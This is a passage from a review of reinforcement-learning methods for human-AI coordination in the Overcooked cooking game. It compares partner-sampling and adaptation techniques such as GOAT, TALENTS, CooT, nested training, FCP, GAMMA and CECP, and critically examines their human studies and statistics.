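GAMMA can give the agent a new simulated partner in every game, but it draws these partners at random, and human-adaptive sampling only shifts the draws toward partners who resemble recorded people. An agent that already works well with most partners learns little from another ordinary one. When it plays with a real person, it still has to work out what kind of partner it has. GOAT (2025) changes how training selects partners, while TALENTS and CooT (both 2025) help the agent recognize a partner during play. Nested training (2026) prepares the agent for partners who are adapting to it at the same time.

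### Why the hardest partner is a poor choice

One way to find useful partners is to train an adversary that looks for those with whom the agent scores worst:

*π maximises J(π, μ), while μ minimises J(π, μ)*

If the adversary can change the partner's policy freely, it will produce a saboteur, such as a cook who blocks the only path to the pots. The agent learns little from practicing with saboteurs about people who are trying to help.

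Requiring the partner to score well with a copy of itself does not solve this. Chaudhary and colleagues explain that a partner can learn a "handshake". For example, it might turn left twice at the start of each game, cook normally if the other player does the same, and block the pots otherwise. It would then score well with its copy and badly with everyone else.

GOAT, short for Generative Online Adversarial Training, prevents this by freezing the generative model. The adversary learns to turn a random code z into another code, z′, and the model's frozen decoder plays the game as the partner with that code. The decoder learned from games between cooperative policies, so it has no examples of handshakes or deliberate blocking to imitate. A penalty for moving codes far from the standard normal distribution also keeps the adversary in the part of the latent space that the decoder was trained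 on.

A frozen model can still produce useless partners. When Chaudhary and colleagues set the adversary to minimize the score, it mostly chose partners from one region of the latent space, and those partners earned very little. The partner that stood still in a corner came from this search.

### Regret

GOAT therefore gives the adversary a different goal, which is to maximize the agent's regret:

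*Regret(π, μ) = J(μ, μ) − J(π, μ)*

Regret is the score the partner gets with a copy of itself, J(μ, μ), minus the score it gets with the agent. High regret means the partner can cook well with somebody, but not with this agent. The agent trains to minimize regret, but it can't affect J(μ, μ), so in practice it maximizes its score with whichever partner the adversary picks.

Suppose the adversary can choose between four partners, with these invented scores:

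| Partner | With its copy | With the agent | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0 | 60 | −60 |
| Beginner | 70 | 110 | −40 |
| Cooks onions | 200 | 190 | 10 |
| Cooks tomatoes | 180 | 80 | 100 |

An adversary that minimizes the score picks the partner who stands still. It will probably keep picking this partner, because the agent has to do all the cooking and can't score much above 60. An adversary that maximizes regret picks the tomato cook. Once the agent learns to help with tomato soup and scores 175 with this partner, the regret falls to 5, and the adversary moves on to the onion cook.

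The example also shows a weakness in this definition. Two beginners together usually score less than a beginner with a competent agent, so a beginner's regret is negative even if the agent could be a much better partner to them. The problem is worse for somebody who fills pots all game and never delivers, because they score zero with a copy of themselves. If they score 100 with the agent and could score 180 with an ideal partner, the agent falls 80 points short, but GOAT computes a regret of −100. Negative regret gives the adversary no incentive to pick these partners, although real people may well play like this. Comparing the agent with each partner's best response would correct this but require training a new policy for every partner the adversary tries, whereas GOAT needs only one extra game between the partner and its copy.

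### GOAT's results

Chaudhary and colleagues trained their generative model on games from an MEP pool and tested GOAT in Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter. When paired with a held-out clone, GOAT learned faster and scored higher in both kitchens than FCP, MEP, CoMeDi and GAMMA. In Multi-strategy Counter it also beat a version of itself whose adversary minimized the score, so the choice of regret seems to matter.

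The adversary's codes were spread widely at first, then concentrated in one region, then moved to another. One would expect this pattern if the agent kept fixing the weaknesses the adversary found, but the plot of the codes does not show what the partners in each region were doing.

The researchers then recruited 40 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person played six games, one with GOAT and one with each of five other agents. In Multi-strategy Counter, GOAT scored 38 per cent more than GAMMA. In Counter Circuit, its score did not differ significantly from that of GAMMA or of an agent trained directly with the MEP pool. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that all three were close to the best possible score there. GOAT beat an agent trained like PPO-BC in both kitchens.

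The 38 per cent gain is large, but the reported statistics overstate how certain it is. Each agent played 40 games, or about 20 per kitchen if the team divided them evenly. Yet the p-values are about 10⁻¹⁶ for the comparison with GAMMA and 10⁻¹⁸⁰ for the one with CoMeDi. A few dozen games with different people could hardly produce p-values this small, so the test probably treated something smaller than a game, such as a time step, as an independent observation.

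The GAMMA agent in this study had also trained only with simulated partners. The study did not include the human-adaptive version, which had the highest average score in Liang and colleagues' own study. It therefore supports choosing partners by regret rather than at random, but it can't show whether regret is a better basis for choosing them than recordings of people.

### TALENTS and the partner's type

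A GOAT agent has to learn within its own network how to tell partners apart. In TALENTS, Li and colleagues make recognition a separate step, treating each cluster of codes in their generative model as a type of partner. They choose the number of clusters by checking how much closer the codes are to their own cluster than to the nearest other one.

During training, the agent is given its partner's cluster. For each cluster, it learns an adjustment that raises or lowers the probability of each of its own actions. For example, it could learn to pick up plates less often with partners who usually deliver the soup.

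When the agent meets somebody new, nobody can tell it the type, so it keeps a weight for each one. With K types, each weight starts at 1/K. After the partner takes action a, TALENTS updates the weights in two steps:

*v_c = w_c · p_c(a)^η / Σ_k w_k · p_k(a)^η*

*new w_c = (1 − α) · v_c + α/K*

Here w_c is the current weight of type c, and p_c(a) is the probability the decoder gives the partner's action a when playing as that type. The first step raises the weight of the types that predicted the action well. η controls how strongly each action affects the weights, and at η = 1 this step is Bayes' rule. The second step takes a fraction α of the total weight and shares it equally among all the types, so no type's weight ever falls to zero. This is known as the fixed-share algorithm.

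Suppose there are two types, fillers and deliverers, with η = 1 and α = 0.05. Fillers pick up an onion with probability 0.6 and a plate with probability 0.2, and deliverers do the reverse. After one onion, the weight on "filler" rises from 0.5 to 0.74, and after ten it is 0.96. If the partner then picks up three plates in a row, the weight falls to 0.88, 0.69 and 0.43, so "deliverer" becomes the more likely type after the third plate. Without the sharing step, ten onions would make "filler" 59,049 times as likely as "deliverer", and "deliverer" would become the more likely type only after 11 plates.

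Li and colleagues tested how much sharing helps by replacing the partner halfway through a game. Without the sharing step, the agent kept its belief about the original partner and earned noticeably less in the second half.

The agent always acts on the type with the highest weight, even if that weight is only slightly ahead, which can lead to worse choices. In the route example from the first section, an agent unsure about its partner did best by taking the safe route B, even though B was not the best response to the reliable partners. An agent that always commits to the most likely type would miss such compromises.

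Fixed-share has a mathematical guarantee, which Li and colleagues interpret to mean that an agent facing a truly new kind of partner at worst falls back on its best response to the closest known type. The guarantee limits a different kind of regret from GOAT's. This regret measures how much worse the agent predicts its partner than it could have by following the best type at each stage. A type can predict most of a partner's steps and still lead the agent to give the wrong help, so accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a good score.

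### TALENTS in a harder kitchen

Li and colleagues designed their version of the game to make a partner's strategy matter more than in the original kitchens. Orders expire, food can burn, fast deliveries earn a bonus, and the two recipes together require three cooking stations. In simulated tests on this version, TALENTS beat GAMMA on average, but not in the Forced Coordination layout.

In the study with people, each participant played three four-minute rounds in one kitchen, with TALENTS, GAMMA and an agent trained directly with the pool. The researchers slowed the agents to the speed of an average human player. TALENTS scored significantly higher than both others (overall effect of agent, F(2,166) = 5.76, p = .003).

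People also rated TALENTS higher for trust and team fluency, but these differences were significant only against the pool-trained agent, so the ratings do not establish that people preferred it to GAMMA. Li and colleagues collected data from 119 participants and excluded those who were inactive or failed attention checks. Judging by the degrees of freedom reported for the F-tests, the score analysis covered about 86 people and the ratings analysis about 64.

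The study shows that TALENTS as a whole works with people, but not which part of the method is responsible. TALENTS differs from GAMMA in how it samples training partners, what its decoder predicts, and its belief about the partner's type. A version without the belief update would have helped separate the effects of these differences, but the study didn't test one with people.

### CooT and the history of play

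CooT (Coordination Transformer) is a small transformer, the kind of network used in language models. It predicts the best action directly from a record of earlier games with the same partner, without using a list of types. Its weights stay the same during play, so any adaptation comes from changes in that record. Machine learning researchers call this in-context learning.

The training data comes entirely from the games between simulated partners and their companions described earlier, with no human games. In their main text, Wang, Chuang and colleagues say all 36 partners come from HSP's pool, but their appendix lists 21 from HSP and 15 from MEP. Each pair has 125 histories, and each history is used with 70 states, for a total of 315,000 training examples. The state in each example does not continue any game in the history, so the network can't succeed by copying what happened next. It has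 to learn how the partner's habits affect the right response.

With a new partner, CooT starts with an empty history. It adds each game after it ends and keeps only the five most recent. In Coordination Ring, a longer history helped only up to a point: CooT averaged 34 points with one game of history, 41 with five and 36 with seven. Wang, Chuang and colleagues suspect that old games become misleading as the pair's way of playing changes.

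Changing the agent's weights during play was much less effective. When the researchers kept training an HSP agent on its games with each new partner, its average score over five kitchens rose by less than 0.2 points. Larger updates made the agent worse in Coordination Ring. A few games apparently contain enough information for a trained network to recognize a partner's habit, but too little to retrain the network.

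They also compared CooT with PLASTIC, an older method that estimates which of several known partners it has and plays the matching response. In Coordination Ring, PLASTIC averaged 19.4 points and CooT averaged 38.3. This suggests that choosing from a fixed list is too restrictive, but the comparison does not test TALENTS, whose types each cover a range of partners.

The comparison with GAMMA is more mixed. In the first game in Coordination Ring, before CooT had any history, both agents scored about 30, but CooT averaged 41 over ten games. In Counter Circuit, CooT scored 21 in the first game and GAMMA scored 10, but CooT's average over ten games was only 23, so most of its advantage there did not come from remembering earlier games.

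CooT also recovers slowly when a partner changes. In one test, the researchers switched between partners that preferred to keep moving, to stand still or to avoid dishes. CooT took one to six games to reach its usual score with the new partner. Games in the human study lasted about 40 seconds, so six games would take about four minutes. TALENTS updates its belief after every action, so it can respond within a game.

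### Did people notice CooT adapting?

Participants in the human study described earlier liked CooT best as a partner. It played eight games in a row with each person, so it could build up a history. CooT also averaged 10.5 points more than MEP, but the ranges overlap because the spread around the average was 9.5 points for CooT and 5.1 for MEP.

Some evidence suggests that people noticed CooT adapting. Nine of the 36 comments about CooT mentioned adaptation, compared with between three and five for each of the other agents. However, when people rated adaptivity directly, they gave CooT 3.1 and MEP 2.9. CooT received 13 negative comments and MEP 11, and several people complained that CooT blocked their way.

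The average over eight games doesn't show whether scores rose as CooT's history grew. A rise wouldn't by itself show that CooT adapted, because people were learning too. A person who has played seven games with an agent knows its habits, so the pair could improve even if the agent never adapts. Randomizing the order of the agents makes the comparison between them fair, but it doesn't separate the agent's adaptation from the person's.

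### Partners who adapt in return

TALENTS and CooT both learned from partners with fixed habits, so their training gave them no incentive to learn how their own behavior would change a partner's plans. A frozen clone has the same limitation. In *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) instead train the agent with partners that adapt to it. They presented the method at AAMAS, a multi-agent systems conference, and the longer paper *NestRL* gives more detail and later results.

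In one version of Overcooked, a pair can make one of three salads. Each salad needs an ingredient from each player's side of the kitchen, so the players have to settle on the same recipe without talking. They fail if both insist on their own recipe, and they can also fail if both switch to the other's.

Training two adaptive agents together would teach them to coordinate, but they could settle on a private signal that nobody else understands. Nested training avoids this by building the agents in levels:

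1. Level 0 consists of hand-written players that each follow a recipe and take no account of their partner.
2. Level 1 agents train with several level 0 players. They don't know which one they have, so they learn to watch and follow. These agents stand in for adaptive people.
3. The level 2 agent trains with several level 1 agents and is the one that will work with people.

Because the lower level stays frozen at each stage, an agent can learn to respond to its partners but cannot invent a signal with them. *NestRL* proves this under fairly strong assumptions, including that one policy can be a best response to every training partner. In a simulated test, agents that had trained together succeeded in every game with their own partner but in only 19 per cent of games with partners from other training runs. The success rate of agents from nested training fell by between 5 and 28 percentage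 points with new partners.

Agents at different levels took on distinct roles. Level 1 agents usually waited, committing to a recipe after their level 0 partner in 86 per cent of games. Level 2 agents learned to break the deadlock by committing first, and did so in 80 per cent of games with level 1 partners. When they committed first, their partners adopted the same recipe 84 per cent of the time.

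In another version of the game, where each partner could make only some of the recipes, the level 2 agent learned to pick up one ingredient and hold it while watching the partner's reaction. Partners who could use that ingredient fetched the matching one after a median of 12 steps, compared with 29 for the others. When the ingredient was unsuitable, the agent switched in 61 per cent of cases. Only 21 per cent of the games in which it switched succeeded, but none succeeded when it kept the unsuitable ingredient.

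### Tests of nested training

In the conference paper, Biswas and colleagues tested the agent with eight simulated adaptive partners it had not trained with, and with no people. It succeeded in 90 per cent of games, compared with 57.5 per cent for the next best agent. In longer rounds of 25 games, the text gives a success rate of 93.5 per cent, but the results for the eight partners average 98 per cent.

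These figures rest on less evidence than ten rounds per partner would normally provide. Every success rate is a multiple of 20 per cent in the five-game rounds and of 4 per cent in the 25-game rounds. This pattern would appear if all ten rounds with a partner had the same result, in which case the repeats add no evidence.

*NestRL* gives a better test of the training method because it applies the method to several kinds of agent. The table shows the agents' success rates with new adaptive partners. PACE learns to identify its partner from recent games, while LIAM and LIAMX learn to predict what the partner will see and do. LILI learns from the previous game with the partner, and Generalist has only a general memory.

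| Agent design | Usual training | Nested training |
|---|---|---|
| PACE | 56% | 83% |
| Generalist | 53% | 87% |
| LIAM | 50% | 70% |
| LIAMX | 35% | 92% |
| LILI | 44% | 68% |
| NestRL | 63% | 82% |

Every design improved, so the gain comes mainly from the training partners and not from a special network. The rows can't be used to rank the designs, because each design faced level 1 partners of its own kind. The test partners were also trained the same way as the training partners, with different random seeds. They wait and follow because they were trained to, and a person might not do the same.

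*NestRL* includes a study with 25 people. Each person played two rounds of five games with NestRL and two such rounds with PACE in its usual form. The pairs delivered a salad in 79.6 per cent of games with NestRL and 52.0 per cent with PACE (p = .024). People felt less rushed with NestRL and rated it more adaptive (4.42 against 2.56). The delivery rate with NestRL also rose during a round, while the rate with PACE stayed flat.

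This is good evidence that NestRL is the better partner in this game, but much of its success may come from going first. An agent that always started the same salad would also do well with anybody willing to follow, without adapting. The rise during a round is also hard to interpret, because people may have learned which salad the agent tended to make. Comparing NestRL with an agent that always leads with one fixed recipe would show how much NestRL gains from responding to the person.

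## How much human data is needed and what it buys

Many of the agents in the last few sections learned only from simulated partners, and several played well with people. Two studies with human players gave conflicting results on whether recordings of people are worth having. In 2021, an agent trained by fictitious co-play (FCP), which needs no human games for training, beat an agent trained with a clone of human players, but in 2024 an agent trained with such a clone scored more than twice as much as an FCP agent.

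### What makes a fair test

Test leakage occurs when an agent learns something in training that helps it on the test but not in real use. This happens with PPO-BC when its test partner is a held-out clone. Liang and colleagues found that PPO-BC roughly matched human-adaptive GAMMA in Counter Circuit when paired with such a clone, but when paired with people, PPO-BC averaged 54 points and GAMMA averaged 91.

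Scores from tests with people can understate the differences between agents, because people adapt to a bad partner and may do more of the work themselves. Participants in the GAMMA study scored higher in later games, and about half described themselves as new to Overcooked. Ratings and preferences can show differences that don't appear in the scores.

Small studies can also miss small differences between agents. Suppose scores with each agent typically vary by 20 points, or one soup, around that agent's average. With 40 games per agent, the difference between two agents' averages has to be about 9 points or more to be statistically significant. A study would need about 250 games per agent to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points.

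### Fictitious co-play

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) wanted practice partners that differ in both habits and skill. They trained 32 self-play agents from different random seeds so that each could settle on its own conventions. To vary skill, they kept three versions of each agent: untrained, partly trained (when it earned about half its final reward), and fully trained. This gave them 96 partners from 32 training runs. They froze these partners and trained a new agent as a best response to the whole pool.

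FCP performed much better with less skilled partners in its training pool. Paired with a held-out clone, it delivered 10.6 soups in 540 steps, but only 4.7 when the pool contained just the fully trained agents. With an untrained partner, the same change cut its score from 8.6 soups to 1.0. The number of self-play agents mattered less. Increasing it from four to 32 raised the score with the clone from 8.4 soups to 10.6, and using 128 raised it only to 10.8.

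For comparison, Strouse and colleagues trained an agent to play with a clone of human players, using the same learning algorithm and network as for FCP. FCP scored higher than this agent when each was paired with the held-out clone, even though leakage should have favoured the clone-trained agent.

In the human evaluation, 114 people recruited through Prolific each played 20 one-minute games, four in each of the five original kitchens, with agents in random order. FCP delivered significantly more soups than the clone-trained agent (t(1707) = 7.8, p < .001) and did at least as well as every rival in each kitchen. The clone-trained agent beat self-play (t(1707) = 4.5, p < .001), as in the 2019 study. The paper shows each agent's average only in charts, but participants earned ten cents per soup and an average bonus of $6.74, which works out to about 3.4 soups per game across all agents.

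People also preferred FCP to the clone-trained agent, though the difference was barely significant (p = .047). They clearly preferred the clone-trained agent to agents from a jointly trained population of 32 (p = .003), although it delivered about the same number of soups as they did.

Strouse and colleagues noticed that people spent most of each game standing still. Self-play agents rarely meet a partner who does this, whereas FCP trains with unskilled partners. FCP moved in 35 per cent of steps, more than any other agent, which suggests that people blocked it less often. It also used the two pots almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

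FCP still used some human games. Strouse and colleagues used results with the held-out clone to choose the pool size and decide which agents to test with people. They also warn that FCP may produce poor partners if a task's reward doesn't match how people approach the task.

### GAMMA's study with people

Liang and colleagues recruited 80 people through Prolific to play one-minute games with nine agents. They used only Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter.

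| Agent | Source of training partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCP | simulated pool | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| CoMeDi | simulated pool | 56.9 | 27.1 |
| MEP | simulated pool | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| PPO-BC | human games | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| GAMMA on FCP | simulated pool | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| GAMMA on CoMeDi | simulated pool | 72.2 | 34.7 |
| GAMMA on MEP | simulated pool | 81.1 | 88.3 |
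| GAMMA on human games | human games | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| Human-adaptive GAMMA | MEP pool and human games | 91.1 | 93.1 |

PPO-BC was the best of the four older methods in Multi-strategy Counter but third in Counter Circuit. Replacing its clone with a generative model of the same human games raised the score by 6 points in Counter Circuit and lowered it by 8 in Multi-strategy Counter. People still rated the agent with the generative model more favourably in Multi-strategy Counter, despite its lower score there.

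The GAMMA paper claims that its human-adaptive version beat the most competitive older methods by 60 and 43 per cent, but its table does not support those figures. In Counter Circuit, human-adaptive GAMMA leads the best older method, MEP, by 20 per cent. In Multi-strategy Counter, it leads PPO-BC by 9 per cent, which is not significant (p = .426). The 60 per cent matches a comparison with CoMeDi, which was not the best older method in either kitchen.

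The reported uncertainty also looks too small. If a soup is worth 20 points, every score is a multiple of 20, so scores that average 26.2 must have a standard deviation of at least 9.3. Even if all 80 people played a game with FCP in Counter Circuit, the standard error would be at least 1.03. The paper reports 0.96, and its smallest p-value is about 10⁻¹¹³. As in GOAT's study, the analysis probably treated several observations from each game as independent.

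Comparing human-adaptive GAMMA with GAMMA on MEP best shows what the human games added, because both start from the same simulated pool. Human-adaptive GAMMA scored 10 points higher in Counter Circuit and 5 points higher in Multi-strategy Counter, or half a soup and a quarter of a soup per game. Liang and colleagues do not test either difference for significance. Some of the gain may come from the longer training that the paper lists for agents using human data.

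Human data may help more when the simulated pool is weaker. Liang and colleagues also report scores from an earlier round of the study, which they label outdated, where GAMMA learned from the FCP pool. Adding human games and fine-tuning only the decoder raised the score from 78 to 83 in Counter Circuit and from 74 to 104 in Multi-strategy Counter. PPO-BC alone scored 98 in Multi-strategy Counter, so a few dozen short human games supplied most of what the FCP pool lacked there.

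### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies included Counter Circuit, so the choice of kitchen cannot explain why FCP's ranking against the clone-trained agent changed. In that kitchen, FCP did at least as well as the clone-trained agent in 2021 but only half as well in 2024.

Differences between the clones may explain part of it. In 2021, Strouse and colleagues recorded five games of 1,200 steps in each kitchen. They describe this as 12,000 steps per kitchen, compared with 18,000 in 2019, but their figure counts each player's actions separately and the 2019 figure does not. Counted the same way, the 2019 figure is 36,000, so the 2021 study had a third as much human data. It used half of that data for its training clone, which learned from about 6,000 actions per kitchen. Liang and colleagues' clones probably learned from between 20,000 and 25,000.

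The 2021 agent may also have made poor use of its clone. Carroll and colleagues found that an agent often stayed idle if it trained with a competent clone from the start, so they began training in self-play. Strouse and colleagues do not mention a self-play phase for their clone-trained agent, and they say that their agents differed only in their training partners. Their version may therefore have been a weaker baseline than PPO-BC.

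Pool size probably explains less of the gap between FCP and PPO-BC. Liang and colleagues built their FCP pool from eight self-play agents instead of 32. In the 2021 tests with a clone, that reduction lowered the score by 14 per cent, from 10.6 soups to 9.1, but in the 2024 study FCP would have had to double its score to match PPO-BC.

Other differences in implementation probably matter more. The 2021 FCP agent trained for a billion steps, ten times as many as the 2024 version. It learned all five kitchens at once and saw only the area around itself, which Strouse and colleagues found made agents more robust. The 2024 version also looks weak beside other reimplementations. With people in Counter Circuit, FCP's score was 90 per cent of MEP's in the 2023 study by Yu and colleagues, but 34 per cent in the GAMMA study, even though Liang and colleagues based their code on Yu and colleagues' work.

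The two studies conflict much less if FCP is set aside. In Counter Circuit, training with a good simulated pool beat training with a human clone (PPO-BC) in both studies. FCP won in 2021, and MEP won by 23 points in 2024. In Multi-strategy Counter, PPO-BC beat MEP by 21 points. The human records from that layout show how people choose between onion and tomato soup and how they signal their choice. A simulated pool may contain few partners who choose the way people do.

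Even this advantage over simulated partners did not last. An agent that Liang and colleagues trained with a generative model of the MEP pool scored 88 in Multi-strategy Counter, about the same as PPO-BC's 85. GOAT, which also trained without human data, later beat a clone-trained agent in both kitchens.

### Data and computation compared

The table compares how much human data and simulated practice go into one finished agent. The figures for GAMMA leave out the simulated practice used to train the MEP pool, which the paper does not report. They include 40 million steps from the 100,000 simulated games, of 400 steps each, used to train the generative model.

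| Method | Human games for training, per kitchen | Simulated steps | Result with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-BC (Carroll and colleagues) | about 8 | at least 3 to 7 million per kitchen | beat self-play over five kitchens |
| FCP (Strouse and colleagues) | none | 33 billion for five kitchens | beat a clone-trained agent |
| HSP (Yu and colleagues) | none | 0.5 or 4.3 billion per kitchen | about a soup more than MEP in Counter Circuit, no gain in Coordination Ring |
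| GAMMA on MEP (Liang and colleagues) | none | 0.14 billion per kitchen, plus the pool | 5 and 24 points more than MEP |
| Human-adaptive GAMMA (Liang and colleagues) | 15 long or 38 short, some kept for testing | up to 0.19 billion per kitchen, plus the pool | 10 and 5 points more than GAMMA on MEP |
| CECP (Zhang and colleagues) | none | about 21 billion for all kitchens | beat five other agents, none of them clone-trained |

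(Where two point gains appear, the first is for Counter Circuit and the second for Multi-strategy Counter. HSP has two possible totals because its paper is inconsistent about how long each policy in the pool trained.)

A few human games can apparently replace a great deal of simulated training if the goal is only to improve on self-play. PPO-BC needed less than half an hour of recorded play per kitchen and a few million training steps. Methods that used no human data scored higher in some studies, but most of these methods used hundreds or thousands of times as much training. Researchers have not compared the two approaches with equal computation, so nobody knows how well an agent trained with a cloned human partner would do after a billion steps.

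Human data is fairly cheap to collect in Overcooked, although researchers often justify training without it by saying that it is expensive. Strouse and colleagues paid people about $10.74 on average for a session with 20 minutes of scored play. At that rate, sixteen games of 1,200 steps, at five steps a second, would cost about $70 for both players. The true cost would be higher because some pairs drop out or play too badly to keep. By comparison, FCP, which trains without human data, needed 33 training runs of at least three days each on a graphics processor, or about 100 processor-days in total. Human data costs much more in tasks where each recording needs a robot, a trained operator or a patient.

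### No curve of score against human games

No published Overcooked study appears to have measured how an agent's score with people changes as the number of recorded games rises, for example from two to four to eight. Each study uses the recordings it has and varies the method.

Comparing different studies is a poor way to measure the effect of the amount of data. The 2021 clones had a third as much data as the 2019 clones, and Strouse and colleagues saw no noticeable difference in how well they played. But the 2021 clones also used a larger network and slightly different inputs, either of which could have made up for the missing games. The GAMMA results suggest that more flexible methods, such as full fine-tuning, need more games. In the early round of tests, the fully fine-tuned agent scored 34 with people in Multi-strategy Counter, compared with 104 for decoder-only fine-tuning.

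The closest available evidence to a curve of performance against data comes from Hanabi, though it has only two points and uses artificial test partners. In Dizdarević et al., training the clone on the full dataset instead of 1,000 games raised the score of a best response by about 3 points with two players and 7 with three.

A proper curve for Overcooked would be straightforward to produce. Researchers could train clones on one, two, four, eight and sixteen games from the same set, train an agent with each clone, and test all five agents with people. They would need to repeat this with different random selections of games, because a clone trained on two games depends heavily on who played them. Finding the early, steep part of the curve should take few participants, but finding where it flattens would take many more, since the differences there might be only a few points.

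### Do clones only expose the agent to more states?

A clone acts more erratically than a fully trained agent, so PPO-BC has to handle many situations that self-play never reaches. This alone might explain why PPO-BC beats self-play. If so, any sufficiently erratic partner would work as well, and the human gameplay data would be unnecessary.

In their 2019 paper, Carroll and colleagues consider whether training with human data helps because it makes agents robust to more situations, and they think this is unlikely. They point out that population-based training should also make agents more robust, yet those agents still did badly with people. A planner can work out what to do in any state, and it too did badly when it was wrong about its partner.

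The argument from population-based training is weak because the populations had only three agents. Strouse and colleagues suspect that such a small population loses its variety. In their own study, a population of 32 agents did significantly better than self-play, though they trained it with a simpler form of joint training.

The planning results are stronger evidence, because the planner improved greatly once it had its partner's true policy. Knowing the partner can therefore matter even when no state is unfamiliar. But this does not show how much of PPO-BC's advantage comes from knowing how people play, because a trained network can fail either by misjudging its partner or by reaching unfamiliar states. Carroll and colleagues accept that training on a wide enough range of states might recover most of the lost performance.

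### OvercookedV2 and missing states

Gessler and colleagues use a guessing game to show how missing states can look like a failure to coordinate. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights an odd-numbered bulb for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other. Bob sees which bulb is lit and has to name the animal.

Bob can always answer correctly by checking whether the number is odd or even, whichever button Alice prefers. But in self-play he sees only the bulbs that his own Alice lights, so he never learns what the other bulbs mean. The researchers trained ten pairs this way, and the agents did well with their own partners but failed with new ones. They then trained a Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random, and he got a perfect score with every partner without needing information about how any particular Alice plays.

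Gessler and colleagues argue that Overcooked is mostly like this game, since varied starting states closed much of the gap between self-play and cross-play. If they are right, human records help largely by exposing the agent to more states, which a designer could get from other sources. FCP's results fit this view, because performance dropped so much when the untrained and half-trained partners were removed. E3T, which used random actions in training, also worked well with people.

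However, Gessler and colleagues' experiment paired agents only with each other. A human player who stands still for five seconds or always takes the long way round may lead an agent into states that no pair of trained agents would reach. A large gap also remained in Coordination Ring.

The researchers then built OvercookedV2, a harder version of the game in which the players need to share information. A sign shows which soup to make, and a wrong soup loses points. In some kitchens, only one cook can see the sign. That cook can press a button to show the recipe to the other, but pressing it also loses points. In self-play, agents avoid this penalty by inventing a signal, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter.

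Varied starting states are not enough in these kitchens. The table shows average scores for three of the six.

| Kitchen | Training | With a copy | With other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple (the button can reveal the recipe) | self-play | 154 | −55 |
| | varied starts | 156 | −17 |
| | FCP | 64 | 46 |
| Test-Time Protocol Simple (players learn only whether a delivery was right) | self-play | 145 | −81 |
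| | varied starts | 161 | −55 |
| | FCP | 35 | 6 |
| Demo Cook Simple (one cook's choice of ingredients shows the recipe) | self-play | 172 | 36 |
| | varied starts | 170 | 112 |
| | FCP | 22 | 1 |

In the first two kitchens, an agent can know every state and still misread its partner's signal. Records of human play would show which signals people tend to use, so they could be more useful here than in the original game. Nobody appears to have tested this with clone-trained agents and people. An agent could not learn every signal from these records, because two people who have never met may have to work one out as they play.

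### A better test of the rival explanation

Researchers could separate the effect of learning how people act from the effect of seeing more states by starting self-play games from states in human games. The agent would practise in the situations people create, but with a partner that does not act like a person. If this agent did as well with people as PPO-BC, the clone's imitation of human choices would have added little. Knott and colleagues started training games from human states, but their agents also had clones as partners, so the experiment did not separate the two effects.

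GAMMA's human-adaptive sampling moves the simulated partners towards recorded people without widening the range they are drawn from. Its gain of 10 points in Counter Circuit is therefore more likely to come from partners who resemble people than from a greater variety of states. This evidence is indirect, and it is limited because training time may have differed and fine-tuning the decoder may also have added some new situations.

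### Varied partners in varied kitchens

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues added varied partners to the cross-kitchen self-play of Jha and colleagues. The resulting method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), has two stages:

1. Train eight agents separately in self-play, each on a stream of generated kitchens. Keep an early, middle and late version of six of them, and set the other two aside for testing.
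2. Freeze the 18 partners and train a new agent with them, changing both the partner and the kitchen from game to game.

The goal is to maximize the average of J(π, μ; m), where μ is a random partner and m is a random kitchen. Earlier attempts to combine the two kinds of variety had not worked well, so Zhang and colleagues gave the agent a second task. A recurrent network summarizes the game so far as a list of numbers, z, and the agent has to predict the next state from z and its own action. Training subtracts this penalty from the reward:

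*λ · average of −ln p(next state | z, agent's action)*

The next state also depends on what the partner does, so z has to contain some information about the partner as well as the kitchen to predict it. If the partner is holding an onion beside a pot, for example, a good prediction includes whether the onion will go in. Removing this prediction task clearly lowered the scores of separately trained agents playing together.

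The study's 73 participants played with CECP and five other agents: FCP, MEP, CoMeDi, PACE and an agent trained with Jha and colleagues' cross-environment self-play method. CECP scored significantly higher than all of them across the two test kitchens, although FCP, MEP, CoMeDi and PACE had trained in those kitchens. Participants also found CECP more adaptive and less frustrating. The paper shows the scores only in charts.

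CECP seems to learn something about its partner's skill. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict from z whether a simulated partner was an early, middle or late version, and its accuracy rose as the game went on. In games with people, those it labelled "late" reported the most experience with Overcooked, although the relationship was loose.

CECP also acts differently depending on its partner's skill. In one Coordination Ring state, the upper pot needs one more onion and the nearer pot needs two. CECP tends to use the nearer pot and leave the upper one to a skilled partner, but when its partner is unskilled, it tends to fill the upper pot itself so that at least one soup starts cooking.

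The variety of partners alone probably does not explain CECP's lead. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the agents in each pool disagreed about what to do in the same state. The average was 0.30 for CECP's pool, 0.31 for FCP's, 0.34 for MEP's and 0.43 for CoMeDi's, where zero means complete agreement. CECP beat methods whose partners were at least as varied by this measure. Its advantage more likely comes from the variety of kitchens, the prediction task, or a longer training run. Each CECP agent trained for three billion steps, but the paper does not report how long the other agents trained.

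This result favours the state-coverage explanation, because an agent can apparently learn to work with people in a new kitchen without any human gameplay data. But the study didn't include a clone-trained agent for comparison, and it used only onion soup, so players didn't face the choice of recipe that seemed to make human data useful in Multi-strategy Counter.

Zhang and colleagues could test this directly by adding a few clones to CECP's 18 partners. The clones would have to play in many kitchens, but the 2019 recordings cover only five. Yang and colleagues' method, which starts the clone from a self-play agent trained across kitchens, might produce such clones. If adding them still raised CECP's score by half a soup per game, human games would be worth collecting in Overcooked, where they cost little.
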